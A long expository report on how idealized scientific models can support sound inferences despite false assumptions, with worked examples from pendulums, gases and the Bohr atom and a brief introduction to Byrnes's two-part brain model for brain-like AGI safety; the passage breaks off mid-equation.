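# Idealized scientific models: when false details still support sound inferences, and the case of a two-part model of the brain

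## What an idealized model is, and what it takes to draw a true conclusion from it

An idealized model is a simplified representation of a real system, built partly on assumptions that its makers know to be false. Nearly every science uses such models. Astronomers calculate the Earth's orbit as though the planet were a single point with mass. Chemists treat a gas as particles that never attract or repel one another, population geneticists write equations for populations with infinitely many members, and economists reason about buyers who know every price. Scientists still rely on conclusions they draw from these models, and since at least the 1980s philosophers of science have argued about when that reliance is justified.

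A valid deduction guarantees a true conclusion only if every premise is true. Someone who believes that whales are fish can validly deduce that whales live in water, which is true, and that whales have gills, which is false. Both arguments have the same form, so logic alone can't separate the true conclusion from the false one. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, raise this problem for science by asking what entitles anyone to infer something about a real system from a description that distorts it. They note that such inferences sometimes fail, and cite Einstein's model of a static universe and the mechanical aether that physicists once thought carried light.

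A model's target is the real system it is about. An explanandum is a particular fact or pattern that someone wants to explain. One target has many explananda. For the solar system, these include the length of the Earth's year, the order of the seasons and the height of the tides. A model that treats the Earth as a point can be used to derive the length of the year but not the seasons, because a point has no tilted axis. A licensed inference is a conclusion that we have good reason to believe about the target, even though the model it is drawn from is partly false.

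### Leaving out, falsifying and rounding off

Idealization, abstraction and approximation are easy to confuse. An idealization is a false assumption deliberately built into a model, as when an astronomer studying the Earth's motion round the Sun treats the Earth as a point. An abstraction omits a feature without introducing anything false, as when the astronomer never mentions the Earth's colour. An approximation is an inexact statement about the real thing, such as giving the year as about 365 days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* has a similar example. Giving the period of a pendulum clock's swing as roughly two seconds is an approximation, while treating its bob as a point and its string as massless is an idealization.

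Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, distinguishes abstraction from idealization in the same way. He adds that abstraction is unavoidable because every description omits something, whereas idealization is optional, at least in principle, since a scientist could try to assert only what is literally true.

Abstraction and idealization are hard to keep separate in practice, especially in mathematics. A physicist who wants to leave out friction usually has to write an equation in which friction is zero. This is an idealization, even if the physicist calls it an omission, because the equation is false of any body that has some friction. Godfrey-Smith finds both abstraction and idealization in the simplest model of natural selection at one genetic locus. Tracking only the gene frequencies at that locus is an abstraction. Assuming an infinite population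 is an idealization, and so, almost certainly, is assuming no mutation. Assuming that fitness stays constant while the environment changes is nearly always an idealization too. A description can therefore be abstract in some respects and idealized in others, though not both about the same feature.

The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that several philosophers, including Nancy Cartwright, use "abstraction" more broadly, to cover some false descriptions, such as those that neglect a cause that is really at work. The narrower usage is better here because abstractions and idealizations need different defences. To defend an abstraction, one must show that the missing feature does not matter to the conclusion. For an idealization, one must also show that the falsehood put in the feature's place does not itself undermine the conclusion.

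### An inexact description and a substitute system

An approximation and an idealization can yield the same equation, which is why people use the words interchangeably. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes them by what they refer to. An approximation is an inexact description of the target. An idealization, as he uses the term, introduces a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties give an inexact description of the target. In this report, "model" means that second system, and "idealization" means the false assumption that leads to it.

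His example is a body of unit mass falling through a weakly resisting medium. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the friction, the speed v changes according to

dv/dt = g − kv

and a body released from rest has, at time t, the speed

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

When k is small and the fall has only just begun, the first term makes up nearly all of the sum, so v(t) = gt describes the fall almost exactly. Used this way, the equation is an approximation, an inexact statement about the real body. It is exactly true of an imaginary body of the same mass falling in a vacuum. A physicist who reasons about that imaginary body has moved from an approximation to a substitute system.

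One can always discard an imagined system, such as a vacuum, and keep the formula as an inexact description of the real one. Trying to find an imagined system that an inexact formula describes exactly can fail. Norton's simplest example is a colony of bacteria that grows by the law n(t) = n(0)e^(kt). The law is inexact because bacteria come in whole numbers and the formula almost never gives one. The fractional error shrinks as the colony grows, but the law does not become exact for an infinite colony. With infinity put in, the formula reduces to "infinity equals infinity", from which no growth rate follows.

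A subtler failure occurs when the substitute system exists but has the wrong properties. As a sphere of radius 1 is stretched in one direction into an ever longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36. The shape approaches an infinite cylinder of radius 1, whose ratio is 2. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid would therefore give an answer about 15 per cent too low, and stretching the ellipsoid further would not help. A substitute system has properties that nobody chose, so a modeller must justify each property separately before using it to draw conclusions about the original system.

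In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik draws a different distinction from Norton's, between an idealization and the idealized representation it makes possible. The assumption that a gas consists of non-interacting point particles is an idealization. The representation it helps scientists reach is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates pressure and volume to temperature. Although the assumption is false of every gas, the law approximately describes the behaviour of most gases, except at low temperatures and high pressures. The law can therefore be useful despite the false assumption, but its success is no evidence that gas particles are points. On Potochnik's view, a person cannot strictly know that PV = nRT in a given balloon, because the equation isn't exactly true there, but can know that the balloon fits the pattern the law describes.

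### Idealizations, mistakes and hypotheses

A false statement in a scientific text may be an idealization, or its author may have believed it. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, distinguishes the two by what scientists do when they learn that the statement is false. They drop a mistake once they discover it. They propose a hypothesis to learn whether it is true, and drop it if it is false. But scientists know from the start that an idealization is false. A geneticist who assumes an infinite population already knows that no population is infinite, so that fact is no reason to change the assumption. The geneticist would drop it only for some other reason, such as a need for more accuracy.

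By this test the aether is an odd item on Luo and Chua's list of failed idealizations, since many nineteenth-century physicists believed in it. A claim that people once believed can also become an idealization later. Potochnik contrasts the infinite population, which no biologist ever took for a fact, with the fixed orbits of electrons. Physicists have refuted the claim that electrons follow fixed orbits, but they still assume it when they want to understand one peculiar pattern in how atoms absorb light in a magnetic field.

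If the modeller is not asserting the idealization, what is the modeller asserting? Mäki's answer uses a model of a national economy with no foreign trade. Four different claims may stand behind the assumption that exports and imports are zero:

- the country's actual trade is too small to matter for the purpose at hand (negligibility);
- the model is only for economies that are closed, or nearly so (applicability);
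- the assumption makes the mathematics manageable (tractability);
- a later version of the model will include trade (early step).

None of these is the claim that the economy is closed, and each could be true. But only the claims of negligibility and applicability bear on whether the conclusion holds for a trading country. That an assumption makes the equations solvable explains why an economist adopted it, but gives no reason to trust the result. Neither does a promise to add trade later, until somebody keeps it. The claims of negligibility and applicability also partly resolve the logical puzzle. The economist's full argument rests on the premise that the actual trade makes too little difference to upset this conclusion, which may well be true, rather than on the premise that there is no trade.

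### The general condition

A conclusion drawn from an idealized model must still follow if the truth replaces the model's false assumptions. More exactly, let T be the model's true assumptions, F its false ones, and F* the truth about whatever F misdescribes. An inference from T and F to a conclusion C is licensed if there is good reason to think that C also follows from T and F*. For example, if we replace "whales are fish" with "whales are sea mammals", it still follows that whales live in water, but it no longer follows that they have gills.

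Luo and Chua trace a closely related principle to the philosopher of physics John Earman, who held that an effect is not genuine if it vanishes when the idealizations are removed. In *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, Rice describes what he calls the standard view, that idealizations in an explanatory model are justified by showing that they are harmless because they distort only features irrelevant to what is being explained. He adds that philosophers who hold this view typically justify the idealizations one at a time. This is risky because two false assumptions can push a prediction in opposite directions and cancel out, so that correcting only one of them makes the prediction worse. All of F therefore has to be replaced with all of F*.

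Norton's falling body shows how the condition works, since here the truth is available for comparison. Suppose that k is 0.1 per second and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The vacuum model and the full equation then give these speeds:

| Time after release | Speed in the vacuum model | Speed with friction | Model too high by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 s | 1.96 m/s | 1.94 m/s | 1% |
| 2 s | 19.6 m/s | 17.8 m/s | 10% |
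| 20 s | 196 m/s | 84.7 m/s | 131% |

Whether the model works depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. The vacuum model implies that the body is moving faster at two seconds than at one, and so does the full equation, whatever the value of k. The vacuum model gives a speed of 19.6 metres per second at two seconds, which is good enough only for someone who can accept an error of 10 per cent. It also implies that the body will eventually exceed any given speed. That is false for every k above zero, however small, because friction keeps the speed below g/k, here 98 metres per second. Earman's principle rules out effects of this kind.

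Whether an idealized model supports a true conclusion depends partly on how accurate the conclusion needs to be. Norton sets no general standard of accuracy, because a 10 per cent error may be excellent in one setting and disastrous in another. The kind of conclusion matters as much. Norton observes that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block when studying how blocks stack, but not how they float. The thing being modelled matters too. Galileo's law of fall, which assumes a vacuum, works well for a cannonball dropped through air but badly for a feather, a comparison Mäki takes from the economist Milton Friedman.

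Potochnik's case from biology is the most instructive of these because the assumption stays fixed while the purpose changes. In a finite population, gene frequencies change by chance from one generation to the next, which biologists call genetic drift. An infinite population has no drift, so a biologist who wants to understand what natural selection contributed to a trait can assume an infinite population to set drift aside. The same assumption would remove what a biologist studying drift wants to understand. If the aim is to represent every important influence on the trait, the assumption is acceptable only if drift was unimportant, which biologists have to find out by studying the population. She concludes more generally that a departure from the truth is acceptable when it is insignificant given the role of the assumption and the purpose of the representation.

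We can therefore judge whether a model is good only relative to a particular conclusion. Godfrey-Smith makes the related point that a description can be very far from the truth and still be a good idealization for its purpose, or close to the truth and a bad one. He also warns that when people pretend some features of a system do not exist, and the resulting compact description works well, they can come to believe that the system contains nothing beyond what the description includes.

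The general condition states what would have to be true, but it doesn't explain how anyone could have good reason to believe that it is true, which is a large practical obstacle. The table above was easy to fill in because the equation with friction has an exact solution. In most cases of interest nobody can do the calculation with F* in place of F, which is often why the modeller idealized, and in many cases nobody knows what F* is. Luo and Chua go further and say that scientists never have a complete and undistorted representation of anything, so every check on a model uses another idealized model. There are also models whose false assumptions, according to Rice and the philosopher Robert Batterman, cannot be removed without destroying the model, and for these it is unclear what the replacement would be.

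The reasons differ between modelling practices. Most later authors start from Michael Weisberg's classification in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007). In Galilean idealization, scientists distort a system to make a problem tractable and intend to correct the distortion later. In minimalist idealization, they build a model that includes only the causes that matter to the phenomenon being explained. In multiple-models idealization, they use several models of one target, each with its own false assumptions, and do not expect a single best model to replace them. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, hold that each kind has its own justification. Mäki prefers to distinguish functions of idealization rather than kinds, which has the advantage of letting one assumption serve more than one function.

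The test case here is a model of the brain by Steven Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* introduces as a physicist who turned to AI safety research. Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which acquires its useful content within a lifetime, and a Steering Subsystem, which supplies innate drives and the signals that train the Learning Subsystem. Real brains are not divided this neatly. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he uses the model to ask how people could safely use an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine with broad human-level abilities, if its builders based it on principles of learning and cognition similar to the brain's. The most important conclusions are therefore about a machine that does not yet exist. They must meet the same condition as conclusions about the speed of a falling body, so they deserve trust to the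 extent that they would still follow from a more accurate account of the brain.

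## Galilean idealization: simplifications meant to be corrected

Scientists can't correct all of a model's false assumptions at once, but they can often correct a few at a time. The philosopher of science Ernan McMullin described this practice in *Galilean Idealization* (1985) and named it after Galileo, who studied falling bodies and pendulums by first ignoring the effects of air. De-idealization means checking or correcting such a simplification by replacing a false assumption with a more realistic one and seeing how this affects the model's conclusions. According to Luo and Chua, McMullin was arguing against Nancy Cartwright's view that explanation has little to do with truth. He thought scientists could use false assumptions and still represent the world, because they could later remove those assumptions.

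*Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (Bakshi, 2022) sets out McMullin's distinction between simplifying the model and simplifying the world. A theorist simplifies the model by writing an equation without air resistance, while an experimenter simplifies the world by pumping the air out of a tube before dropping a feather down it. McMullin credits Galileo with the idea behind such experiments, which is to study the causes in a complex situation separately and then combine them.

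Theorists make these simplifications in two ways. Sometimes they deliberately simplify or omit a known feature, and they can usually use theory to work out how to put it back. Other times they leave a feature unspecified because nobody knows what it is yet, which is closer to abstraction. McMullin's example is Rutherford's atom, which had a small, heavy nucleus of unknown composition. Physicists could complete that model only by making new discoveries.

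### A simplification with a known error

The pendulum shows how a correction works when the theory is complete. Let L be the length of the string, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the angle between the string and the vertical at a given moment. Without air resistance, and with a weightless string that doesn't stretch, the bob obeys

d²φ/dt² = −(g/L) sin φ

This equation has no simple solution. If we replace sin φ with φ, it does, and the time for one full swing is

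T = 2π√(L/g)

The replacement is false for every angle except zero. It overstates the pull back towards the middle, so the model pendulum swings slightly too fast. Restoring the sine gives a series of corrections that depend on the amplitude θ, the largest angle the pendulum reaches, measured in radians. With the first of them,

T ≈ 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ²/16)

| Amplitude | First correction lengthens the swing by | Exact calculation lengthens it by |
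| --- | --- | --- |
| 5° | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 20° | 0.76% | 0.77% |
| 60° | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| 90° | 15.4% | 18.0% |

The simple law is therefore off by about 0.8 per cent at 20° and about 7 per cent at 60°. The assumption behind it is off by much more at 60°, where φ exceeds sin φ by 21 per cent. The law's error is smaller because the bob only reaches 60° at the ends of its swing.

Someone who knows the error term can calculate the largest amplitude at which the simple law is accurate enough for their purpose. To keep the error below 1 per cent, θ²/16 must stay below 0.01, which limits the amplitude to about 23°. For an error of 0.1 per cent, the limit is about 7°. A clockmaker needs even greater accuracy, because at an amplitude of only 2°, a clock whose pendulum length was calculated from the simple law would still lose between six and seven seconds a day.

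The correction also shows which conclusions depend on the false assumption. Galileo's own law, which Wayne quotes in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, is that the time of swing is proportional to the square root of the string length. The correction factor does not contain the length, L, so a pendulum four times as long as another takes exactly twice as long to swing at the same amplitude. This holds even at 90°, where the simple law gets each time badly wrong. But the simple law also implies that a pendulum takes the same time over wide swings as over narrow ones. That conclusion fails once the sine is back in the equation, so by Earman's principle the equal timing was never a genuine effect.

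### What a successful correction is evidence for

McMullin thought that successful corrections were evidence that a model captures something real about its object. In the central passage, quoted in Saatsi's *Models, Idealisations, and Realism* (2015), he argues that if a model matched the observations without resembling the object's real structure, there would be no reason to expect corrections based on belief in that structure to improve its predictions. Since such corrections work fairly consistently, McMullin saw a strong argument for a moderate scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true of things we can't directly observe.

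The argument depends on where the correction comes from. The 16 in θ²/16 follows from the same mechanics that gave the simple law, and nobody chose it to fit measurements of wide swings. If someone had found the simple law by fitting a curve to narrow swings and then fitted another term to wide ones, the improvement would be no evidence about what makes pendulums swing.

Saatsi accepts the argument for cases like the pendulum but thinks it leaves out what the model gets right. He proposes that an idealized model succeeds because it implies a less specific truth about its target, and this truth, together with the laws of nature, is enough for the prediction. The dimensions of a real pendulum clock and the force on its bob lie within some rough range, and the ideal pendulum is a particularly simple system within that range. Any other system in the range would have predicted the clock's behaviour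 about as well. On this view, the model's success supports the belief that the clock lies within the range, but it doesn't support the details that make the ideal pendulum simple.

This qualification matters for McMullin's example from atomic physics. In 1913 Niels Bohr modelled the hydrogen atom as an electron circling a nucleus. He treated the nucleus as fixed, as if it had infinite mass. The electron obeyed Newtonian mechanics but could occupy only certain orbits, and it gave off no radiation while it stayed in one. From the electron's mass and charge, the speed of light and Planck's constant, Bohr could calculate the Rydberg constant, which determines the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. His result matched the measured value to three figures.

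Physicists could then correct the model piece by piece. Giving the nucleus its actual mass, about 1,836 times the electron's, lowers the calculated constant by about 0.05 per cent. In 1916, Arnold Sommerfeld replaced Newtonian mechanics with relativity, because an electron in the lowest orbit would move at a little under 1 per cent of the speed of light. His version predicted hydrogen's fine structure, an observed slight splitting of its spectral lines. For slow electrons, it reduced to Bohr's model. McMullin also listed circular orbits as an idealization, but Luo and Chua point out that Bohr allowed for ellipses and used circles because the calculation gave the same result for a single electron.

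Theory supplied Sommerfeld's correction and measurement confirmed it, which looks like just what McMullin had in mind. But Sommerfeld got the splitting right by adding relativity to a model that wrongly gave electrons definite orbits, so a successful correction can't show that the whole model is true. It is better evidence for something like Saatsi's less specific truth, in this case that a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies and that these depend in a particular way on a few constants. Luo and Chua note that physicists still use the Bohr–Sommerfeld model as a first approximation to hydrogen's energy levels.

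Other parts of the model were harder to correct. According to classical electrodynamics, an electron moving in a circle should radiate. If we add that radiation to Bohr's model, the electron loses energy and falls into the nucleus, so the supposed correction destroys the model. Luo and Chua cite the historian Helge Kragh, who found that persistent disagreements with experiment were a major reason physicists gave up the Bohr–Sommerfeld theory, even before Schrödinger produced a replacement.

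### When getting closer to the ideal does not help

The pendulum is a convenient case because its error shrinks to zero as the amplitude does. In 1991 the philosopher Ronald Laymon made this a general condition, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Scientists may apply conclusions about the ideal system to real ones if systems that come closer and closer to the ideal also behave more and more like it.

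The ellipsoid from the previous section fails this test, but Norton also describes a capsule that passes. The capsule is a sphere of radius 1 with an ever longer cylinder inserted between its two halves. Both shapes approach the same infinite cylinder as they lengthen, but only the capsule's ratio of surface area to volume approaches the cylinder's ratio of 2.

| Overall length | Ratio for the capsule | Ratio for the ellipsoid |
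| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (the sphere) | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 2.07 | 2.37 |
| 200 | 2.01 | 2.36 |
| Limit as the length grows | 2 | 3π/4, about 2.36 |

As the capsule gets longer, its rounded ends stay the same size, so they matter less and less. The ellipsoid's taper stretches with its length, so its radius halfway between the middle and the tip is always 0.87, whereas the cylinder's radius is 1 everywhere.

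The ellipsoid also shows that Laymon's condition supports an inference only if we read it as requiring the difference from the ideal to become as small as we like. Steady improvement doesn't guarantee this. The ellipsoid's ratio starts at 3 and moves closer to the ideal value of 2 at every step, but it never gets below about 2.36.

A limit is called singular when the behaviour of systems near the ideal does not approach the behaviour of the ideal system. Wayne argues that Galileo's pendulum is an example once air resistance is included. For bobs like Galileo's, part of the drag grows with the square of the speed. Any such drag, however small, makes the swings eventually die away, whereas a pendulum without drag swings for ever. The usual method of correction starts from the frictionless solution and adds small terms, but over a long time those terms grow without limit. Physicists have better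 methods, which assume from the start that the amplitude and timing of the swings change slowly. Wayne objects that this assumption comes from watching pendulums and not from the theory, and he concludes that even one of McMullin's standard examples is not fully correctable in McMullin's sense.

Wayne's argument only slightly limits what one can infer from the frictionless model. He grants that the model works well over short times. Its qualitative error concerns the long run, where nobody should trust a model without friction anyway. One can also calculate the damped motion numerically, in small time steps, without assuming that anything changes slowly, and use the result to check the approximate methods.

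Infinite idealizations make the problem harder. A boiling kettle contains a finite number of particles, as Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues note in *Infinite Idealizations in Science*, but physicists commonly describe boiling with models that have infinitely many. Batterman thinks some idealizations, including these, cannot be removed.

### Do scientists really correct their models?

Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, object that modellers can rarely reverse their simplifications. In their examples from economics, economists often started with a simple model, sometimes one borrowed from another field, rather than simplifying a detailed picture of an economy, so they had no fuller version to go back to.

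One case is the economist Frank Knight's model of a rational person, who has perfect knowledge and perfect foresight. Adding some ignorance is not a simple correction, because Knight distinguished two kinds: risk, to which we can attach probabilities, and genuine uncertainty, to which we can't. He also came to see that his all-knowing person had no need of intelligence and was a kind of slot machine. To correct the model, an economist would have to give this person an ability to reason, which Knight's version never had.

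Knuuttila and Morgan also argue that the parts of a model depend on one another. A cause that the modeller left out may interact with the causes already in the model, so adding it changes their effects too. Factors that are each small enough to neglect may make a difference together. Some assumptions are needed for the mathematics, and the model stops working without them. Corrections that work in one setting also don't always work in another. For example, a model of behaviour that economists have adapted for an anti-poverty programme in one place may need quite different changes elsewhere.

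The point about history seems to me the weaker part of this objection, because how a model arose does not affect which of its conclusions are safe. The error term for the pendulum would be the same if Galileo had simply guessed the law. The interdependence of assumptions is more serious, because if correcting one assumption changes the effect of the others, a modeller can't add up separate error terms and trust the total.

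Potochnik objects that scientists seldom try to correct their idealizations. In a passage from her 2017 book that Luo and Chua quote, she argues that some idealizations are permanent, because scientists do not aim to make the representation more accurate by removing them. They may keep an idealization because it helps them represent the main causal influences, or because a fuller model would be too complex for their computers or their minds. She adds that they put little effort into controlling the influence of their idealizations. If she is right, scientists' use of idealizations does not depend on a plan to correct them later.

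### Comparing a model with a less idealized one

Luo and Chua reply that these objections assume too demanding a standard. Weisberg, for instance, took complete representation to be the ultimate goal of Galilean idealization, a standard no model would ever meet. McMullin wrote only of adding the complications back gradually. Luo and Chua therefore ask whether a model is close enough, for the purpose at hand, to something we have reason to think is more realistic, even if that contains idealizations of its own. Scientists may keep using the simpler model after this check, since it may be easier to work with or explain more.

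They distinguish several ways to make the comparison. The strictest stays within one family of models and varies a parameter, as with the pendulum's amplitude. Another example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which the van der Waals equation extends:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here a represents the attraction between molecules and b the space they take up. Setting both to zero gives back the ideal gas law. The two terms make little difference at low pressure and high temperature, so the ideal gas law is safe to use under those conditions. The van der Waals equation still treats molecules as featureless hard spheres, but it predicts the behaviour of real gases better than the ideal gas law and, unlike that law, predicts that gases condense into liquids.

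Where no parameter connects two models, scientists can check whether the same feature appears in both. Early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and they contained singularities, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. Physicists long suspected that the symmetry had produced them. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities occur under much more general conditions, without the symmetry. Their theorems assumed that there are surfaces from which light cannot escape outwards, and Demetrios Christodoulou later showed how such surfaces can form. These results are good evidence that the symmetry was not responsible, although in the theorems "singularity" means that some paths through spacetime come to an end, which need not involve infinite curvature.

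Luo and Chua extend this kind of comparison to models of different things. Physicists can define the energy of gravitational waves precisely only in a model where spacetime becomes flat at infinite distance. Henrique Gomes and Carlo Rovelli argue that these waves carry energy by comparing them with electromagnetic waves. Physicists use a similar idealization for electromagnetic waves and can correct it in a similar way. Such an argument needs more than matching equations, because two systems can share some mathematics without sharing the physical property in question.

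The last kind of check is whether a model's predictions keep getting closer to measurements as scientists refine the model. A single good prediction is weak evidence. Newton's law of gravitation at first seemed to account for only about half of the observed turning of the Moon's orbit. Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation to the next order of approximation and recovered the missing half, so the error had been in the approximation, not the law. The Bohr–Sommerfeld theory did well on this check for hydrogen but failed it elsewhere, when further refinements no longer brought its predictions closer to the measurements.

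McMullin would have given less weight to this. He considered a model suspect if physicists had no theoretical justification for its corrections, however well it predicted. Luo and Chua answer that a model's predictions are very unlikely to keep improving across many different experiments by accident. That seems right for the kinds of predictions the experiments tested. But this success is much weaker support for the model's description of the underlying system, as Bohr's orbits show, and we can't have such support for a target that nobody can yet measure, such as a brain-like AGI.

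Their reply preserves the most useful part of McMullin's account. A scientist can have good reason to trust a particular conclusion without knowing the whole truth about the target or retracing the steps that led to the model. This largely answers Knuuttila and Morgan's point about reversal, but only partly answers Potochnik. Even if scientists often leave their idealizations unchecked, that alone doesn't justify their conclusions, though they may have some other justification that doesn't involve correction.

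The weaker standard also gives less assurance, since comparing two models tests only the assumptions on which they differ. If both contain the same error, they may lead to the same false conclusion. Someone also has to judge which model is more realistic. In physics a well-tested theory often settles this, and Luo and Chua claim only that their account holds for physics and perhaps beyond it. An economist comparing Knight's all-knowing person with one who attaches a probability to every possible event has two false models and may have no theory good enough to settle which is closer to real people.

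## Minimalist idealization: keeping only the causes that make a difference

Chemists still use the ideal gas law, although they have had the more accurate van der Waals equation since 1873. Minimalist idealization, as Weisberg defined it in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, gives them a better reason than convenience to keep an idealization they could correct. The modeller includes only the causes that matter to the phenomenon being explained and does not plan to add the rest later. A finished explanation can therefore leave out details that scientists know, and adding them can make it worse.

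The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with lung cancer. Smoking makes a difference to most cases, while any one carcinogen in tobacco smoke makes a difference to only a small share. The philosopher Elliott Sober, by contrast, held that the separate carcinogens explain the disease more deeply than smoking does. He argued that detail never spoils an explanation, since the worst one can say of a very detailed one is that it explains too much.

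He is right about deduction, since a conclusion that follows from a few premises still follows when someone adds more true ones. But as the list gets longer, it becomes harder to see which premises the conclusion needs, and therefore which changes in circumstances would undermine it. Catherine Elgin (2022) goes further in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, arguing that modellers ought to neglect some details because too much information hides patterns, and many real regularities show up only under idealizing assumptions.

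### Removing premises until the conclusion fails

In *Depth*, Strevens (2011) offers the most explicit procedure for finding the causes that matter. He thinks a good explanation gives the least detailed causal story that still implies the phenomenon being explained, or at least makes it very probable. He calls this the kairetic account, from the Greek *kairos*, a decisive point.

A broken window shows the steps. Begin with a causal model, which here means a set of true premises about causes that together entail that the window broke. Suppose they are these:

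- A red rock with a mass of 300 grams hit the pane at 12 metres per second.
- This happened at seven minutes past three.
- Any rock that hit the pane with more than 5 joules of energy would break it.

The rock carried about 22 joules, so the window broke. The derivation must also go from cause to effect. A detective can deduce from glass on the floor that something hit the window, but the glass does not explain the impact.

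The next step is to delete every premise the entailment doesn't need, such as the colour and the time. A premise that the entailment does need can sometimes be weakened. The mass and speed, for example, can be replaced with the weaker claim that the rock carried more than 5 joules. That claim and the one about the pane's fragility have to stay, so they describe the difference-makers. The other 17 joules affected how far the glass flew but not whether the window broke.

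It is less clear where the weakening should stop. "Either a rock or a sonic boom hit the pane hard enough" is even weaker and still entails that the window broke. Strevens rules it out by requiring cohesion, which means that the processes that could make a premise true must be close neighbours in terms of fundamental physics. Two rocks of slightly different mass are close neighbours, but a rock and a sonic boom are not.

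Critics find this requirement vague, and it counts against explanations that scientists are happy with. Ecologists use the Lotka–Volterra equations to explain why predator and prey numbers rise and fall. The equations apply both to lions and zebras and to spiders and flies, though the two pairs have little in common physically. Strevens accepts such explanations as long as they rest on a framework, a set of things that scientists take for granted. Scientists treat some parts of the system as black boxes and ask only what follows from the parts' behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strevens seems to agree that these explanations are not very deep on their own, and Potochnik objects that scientists themselves don't judge them this way.

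Someone drawing a conclusion about spiders and flies does not have to settle this. If the conclusion follows from the way predators and prey affect each other's numbers, it holds for any pair that interacts in that way. But one does have to check the claim about the black boxes separately for each pair.

The procedure can also remove a population's entire history from an explanation. Biologists explain why many species have equal numbers of males and females by showing that natural selection brings a population of the right kind to that ratio from any starting point. Strevens leaves out the particular changes the population went through because they make no difference to its final ratio.

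### Why assume something false instead of leaving it out?

Deleting and weakening true premises produces only abstractions, so idealizations need a separate explanation. Strevens illustrates his with Boyle's law, under which the pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume at a fixed temperature. The standard derivation assumes that molecules have no size, never collide and exert no long-range forces. Collisions do influence a real gas, but according to Strevens they make no difference to whether it obeys Boyle's law. The physicist denies something that everyone knows to be true and so draws attention to the fact that it doesn't matter here, which philosophers call flagging an irrelevance.

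The calculation uses a quantity called the partition function, Z, which adds up all the states a gas can be in, weighted by their relative probability. If the N molecules do not interact, each has the whole volume V available to it. The number of states then grows in proportion to V for one molecule and to V^N for all of them together. With k as Boltzmann's constant and T as the temperature, the pressure is

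P = kT × d(ln Z)/dV = NkT/V

and Boyle's law follows. If the molecules do interact, the position of each affects all the others, and a very complicated sum over positions replaces V^N. Physicists can handle that sum too, and the result is the virial expansion:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

B comes from interactions between pairs of molecules, C from interactions among three, and so on. In a dilute gas V is large, so every term after the 1 is small.

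Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, use this expansion to show that the assumption of no interactions correctly flags the interactions as irrelevant only because they also drop out of the more accurate derivation. If the interactions had not dropped out, a physicist who made the same assumption would have flagged them as irrelevant by mistake. A reader can therefore learn from an idealization what the modeller believes to be irrelevant, but needs other evidence that the belief is correct.

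### Testing by intervention and by size of error

According to James Woodward, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention changes C in a way that can affect E only through C, as in a well-run randomized trial. Birth control pills don't explain why a man who takes them doesn't get pregnant, because he wouldn't get pregnant without them either. Woodward also wants an explanation to show how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. The sex ratio, for example, depends on how much parents have to invest in a son or a daughter, and if one requires more investment than the other, the numbers of males and females can be unequal.

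Strevens tests whether a cause makes a difference by removing a premise from a model, while Woodward does it by changing something in the world. The two tests can give different results when there is a backup cause. Suppose Billy's rock breaks a bottle just before Suzy's would have hit it. If we delete Billy's throw from the true account of how the bottle broke, what remains no longer entails the breaking, so his throw made a difference. But if someone had stopped Billy from throwing, Suzy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. An experimenter has to stop Suzy as well to find out what Billy's rock could do. In a system with many backups, an experimenter who removes one cause at a time can wrongly conclude that none of them does anything.

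In 2002, Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober proposed a test for the idealizations themselves. An idealization is harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted value of the effect. Rice discusses this test in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*. Of the three tests, it is the closest to the general condition for a licensed inference, and like that condition it depends on how large an error is acceptable.

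### One gas, several explananda

Carbon dioxide shows how the answers change with the question. Take one mole of it at 300 K, or 27 °C. Its standard van der Waals constants are about 3.64 bar·litre²/mol² for the attraction between molecules (a) and 0.0427 litres per mole for the space they take up (b). The two equations then give these pressures:

| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Van der Waals lower by |
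| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22.4 litres | 1.114 bar | 1.108 bar | 0.5% |
| 1 litre | 24.9 bar | 22.4 bar | 10% |
| 0.5 litres | 49.9 bar | 40.0 bar | 20% |

If we want to explain why the pressure in the 22.4-litre container is about 1.1 bar, the size of the molecules and the attraction between them are not difference-makers. We can leave both out and still derive the pressure. They are difference-makers for an engineer who needs the pressure in the one-litre container to within 5 per cent, although the molecules and the forces between them are the same.

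Boyle's law behaves similarly. According to the van der Waals equation, halving the volume from 22.4 litres multiplies the pressure by 1.99, which is close enough to doubling for most purposes. Halving it from one litre multiplies the pressure by only 1.78.

Now suppose that someone wants to know why carbon dioxide turns into a liquid under pressure. At 300 K this happens at a little under 70 bar. If we set the attraction to zero, the van der Waals equation for one mole becomes

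P = RT/(V − b)

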